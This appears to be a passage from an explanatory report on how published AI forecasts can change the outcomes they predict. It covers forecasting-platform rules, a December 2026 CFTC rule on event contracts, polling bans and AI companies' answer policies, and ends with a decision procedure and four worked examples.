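If people consult several independent models, a mistake by one of them reaches fewer people, and disagreement between the models shows readers how uncertain the forecast is. But really independent models are hard to find. Kohli calculates that even very many equally popular AI providers would be equivalent to only about 3.5 independent investors. Readers can also ignore the disagreement and pick the forecast they like best.

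Declining to answer avoids publishing a number, but people can sometimes infer the number from the refusal. Suppose 5% of banks are in trouble, and an adviser declines to answer questions about 90% of those and 1% of healthy banks. When it declines, there is an 83% chance that the bank is in trouble. A safety check that withholds only dangerous forecasts, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, could leak information this way if people know that somebody asked. The operator can prevent this by declining every question of a certain kind before the model has produced a forecast. But people then also lose the reassuring answers and the useful warnings, and may get a worse forecast from somebody else.

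### What forecasting platforms and regulators require

The forecasting platform Metaculus has the clearest existing rule on feedback. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to avoid questions where the crowd's forecast could have a harmful self-fulfilling or self-defeating effect. Metaculus weighs the benefits against the risks and won't publish a question that poses a significant risk, though it admits that these effects are often hard to assess. It also generally rejects questions that would reward someone for causing harm to change the answer, and questions about when a particular person will die. These rules apply to private questions too.

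Volunteer moderators review the questions, and Metaculus's shorter approval checklist for them has no item on feedback. The checklist discourages questions that depend on whether someone says particular words, such as whether a losing candidate will concede. The stated reason is that these questions lead to disputes about vague language. Avoiding them also removes some cases where one person controls the outcome.

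In *What questions would you like to see forecasts on*, an online discussion among members of the effective altruism movement, one participant worried that members might adopt whatever belief a forecast predicted for the movement, and then trust the next forecast more because the last one came true. A reply suggested asking about AI, climate change or pandemics directly instead of what members will think about them.

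US law deals mainly with bettors who might change an event. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* explains that exchanges may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. In June 2026 the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed reviewing sensitive contracts one at a time instead of banning five categories. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that, in sport, the proposal favoured contracts on combined results, such as a final score, over contracts on one person's actions. A player can miss a shot on purpose more easily than fix the final score.

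The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. It covers event contracts on crime, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, which includes sport. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are against the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. It will weigh the risks of manipulation and misuse of confidential information against benefits such as the information in the price. If it issues no order within the 90-day review, trading can continue. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

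Elections are not among the five categories, and none of the listed factors directly concerns a price that changes an event because people read it. The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), treats contract prices as useful information about how likely events are. But the more people rely on a price for that information, the more it can influence them.

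Polling laws come closer to regulating feedback. Italy bans the publication of polls in the 15 days before a vote, and France bans it on election day and the day before. Britain bans the publication of exit polls, and forecasts based on them, until voting ends. These laws delay publication, but campaigns can still commission private polls while the public sees none. The British ban doesn't cover AI forecasts that use no exit-poll data, so a voter could ask a chatbot for one just before voting.

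### What AI companies say

AI companies have restricted how their chatbots answer some election and personal questions, mostly for reasons other than feedback. In 2024, mainly out of concern about false information, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many election questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic directed people with voting questions to outside sources. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not directly answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the user think it through instead. This also limits feedback, because the user gets no verdict to fulfil or defy.

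As of early December 2026, no large AI company or specialist AI forecasting company appears to have published a rule specifically about forecasts that could change their own outcomes. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* tells customers to define exactly what counts as "yes", set a deadline and copy a market's fine print word for word, but it doesn't mention feedback. The company's prompt for decision forecasts, described earlier, does tell the AI that it will influence the decision. Khosrowi and colleagues observe that researchers in the ethics of algorithms have studied bias and discrimination far more than this problem, which may help explain why companies have so few rules about it.

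The guide also lets customers supply the current market price along with the question, and an operator could use that price to estimate feedback. The gap between the price and the AI's forecast is a rough measure of how much the forecast will surprise people.

### A procedure for deciding

Fybish and Susnjak suggest assessing how much harm the feedback could do before measuring how strong it is. They would put people in charge of every high-impact use, even if the feedback is weak, and allow automatic retraining where the feedback is strong but the consequences are minor. The steps below follow that order but have not been tried in practice.

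1. List the readers who could still change the outcome. If there are none, release the forecast.
2. Work out what the worst plausible reaction would cost. If it could cost lives or people's livelihoods, have a named person decide who may receive answers to questions of this kind. Make that decision before running the model, so that a refusal reveals nothing.
3. Run the model and multiply the slope by the surprise, which is the forecast minus what readers already expect. If the direction of the feedback is uncertain, calculate each direction separately instead of averaging them.
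4. If the shift is only a point or two, release the forecast normally. If it is larger, ask a conditional question or request an unread-answer forecast, and state the assumed reaction.
5. Record who received the forecast and when. If similar questions come up often, run a randomised test.

The two-point limit in the fourth step is a matter of judgement. A newspaper might accept a larger shift in a forecast about a song contest than in one about a bank.

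### Four questions

A financial newsletter asks an AI whether a small company's shares, now worth $10, will close above $11 on Friday. Subscribers can buy within minutes and the market is thin, so suppose the slope is 0.4. If investors expected 30%, publishing a forecast of 60% adds 12 points to the chance. Subscribers who buy after the jump may lose money when it fades. After Cramer's tips, when there was no other news, people who bought at the next morning's price and held for 50 days did about 2.6% worse than if they had owned similar companies. The newsletter should forecast the company's sales instead of its share price. If it does print price forecasts, it should send them to all subscribers at the same moment and forbid its staff to trade on them. A newsletter that covers hundreds of small companies could also withhold a random half of its forecasts to measure their effect on prices.

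A newspaper asks an AI whether the state's governor will win again. The AI forecasts a 72% chance, and readers already expect about 70% because of the polls. With a slope of 0.04, publishing the forecast shifts the governor's chance by less than a tenth of a point. Even if the forecast were 40%, the governor's chance would fall by only 1.2 points. The editor should decide in advance to publish forecasts for all such races on a fixed schedule, subject to any polling ban, and print the expected vote share beside the chance of winning. A chatbot that gives the same forecast shouldn't add that there is no need to vote.

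The third question is whether soldiers from two neighbouring countries will exchange fire on their border before 31 March. The AI forecasts 60%, and most people expect 20%. If the warning deters the attacker, with the slope of −0.18 used earlier, it cuts the chance by about seven points. If it provokes one side, with a slope of +0.12, it adds about five. A mistake could get people killed, so a person has to decide what to release. The defence ministry can receive private forecasts for each troop movement it considers. Residents near the border also need a warning, which could describe how to prepare and where to go without giving a probability of attack. Telling them nothing would also be risky. The operator can't run a randomised test on a single border, and the new US rule may leave no American market price to show what people expect.

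Finally, suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Will I resign by June?" The chance is 50%, the user expects 30%, and the slope is 0.5, so hearing "50%" would raise the chance to 60%. The chatbot could instead say, "About 20% if your manager agrees to shorter hours, and about 80% if not", and help the user decide whether to ask for them. It should never give the forecast to the employer, who might respond by cancelling a promotion and so cause the resignation. If thousands of users ask this question, the company could invite some of them to a trial, show the single figure to a random half of the participants, and ask everyone in July whether they resigned. It would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect.
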